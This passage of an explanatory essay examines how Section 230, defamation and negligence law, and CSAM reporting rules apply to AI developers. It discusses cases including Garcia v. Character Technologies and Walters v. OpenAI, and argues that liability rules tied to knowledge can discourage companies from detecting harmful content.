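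Protection is most plausible when a chatbot repeats a user's words or quotes a website accurately, and much less plausible when the model adds a false accusation or a method of self-harm that nobody supplied. Courts have drawn a similar distinction for websites by asking whether the service materially contributed to what made the content unlawful.

Courts have not reached the question in several important cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the company relied on a free speech defense instead. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the claims proceed and treated the app as a product for some of them. The judge declined at that stage to hold that the app's outputs were speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the decision.

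Even without Section 230, a developer isn't automatically liable. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely connected him with embezzlement, and a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. The court's reasons included OpenAI's warnings about errors and the lack of evidence that the company had been negligent. A developer with a record of reasonable precautions may therefore have a good defence, which is an incentive to take them.

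### When looking creates liability

Section 230 exists partly because earlier law discouraged companies from checking the content they hosted. In 1991, a New York court held that CompuServe wasn't liable for a defamatory newsletter it carried but hadn't reviewed. In 1995, another court treated Prodigy, a competitor, as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. A company could increase its liability by trying to remove bad material, so Congress changed the law in 1996.

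The same problem could return for AI developers if liability depends on what they know. Suppose two image services each hold 1,000 illegal pictures. The first runs a detector, finds 900 and removes 870 promptly, but a backlog delays the other 30. The second waits for complaints, receives 50 and acts on all of them.

| | Runs a detector | Waits for reports |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal pictures removed promptly | 870 | 50 |
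| Illegal pictures left up | 130 | 950 |
| Left up although the company knew | 30 | 0 |

If a company is liable only for pictures it knew about, the careful service faces 30 claims and the passive service faces none. If it is liable for every picture, the careful service faces 130 claims and the passive service faces 950, so looking for illegal pictures leads to fewer claims. But liability for every picture would also push both services to delete any picture that might conceivably be illegal.

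Evidence can have a similar effect even when the legal standard is different. Adam Raine's parents use flags from OpenAI's own system to argue that the company knew their son was in danger. They would not have this evidence if OpenAI had no detector. A company that ignores its own warnings should not be excused, but the case also gives lawyers at other companies a reason to advise against collecting flags that nobody has time to review.

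Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by asking what a company should have known, as negligence law does, or by making safeguards compulsory, as the EU's new ban does. They can also protect companies that search in good faith and act on what they find, though a company that ignores hundreds of serious flags wouldn't deserve that protection.

American law on CSAM still relies on voluntary searching. Providers must report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it, but the statute expressly doesn't require them to look for it. A company can therefore avoid reports by not checking, which seems perverse. One reason for the arrangement is constitutional. Police generally need a warrant to search private files, and if the government forces a company to do the searching, a court may treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence.

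Riana Pfefferkorn warns in Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025) that an FTC settlement with a large platform, which the agency had accused of "doing little to block" CSAM, could let defendants challenge the searches that led to their prosecution. Her concern applies most clearly to scanning users' files and reporting them. A rule that only required developers to block their models' own abusive images would produce no evidence against the user, so it should pose less risk to prosecutions.
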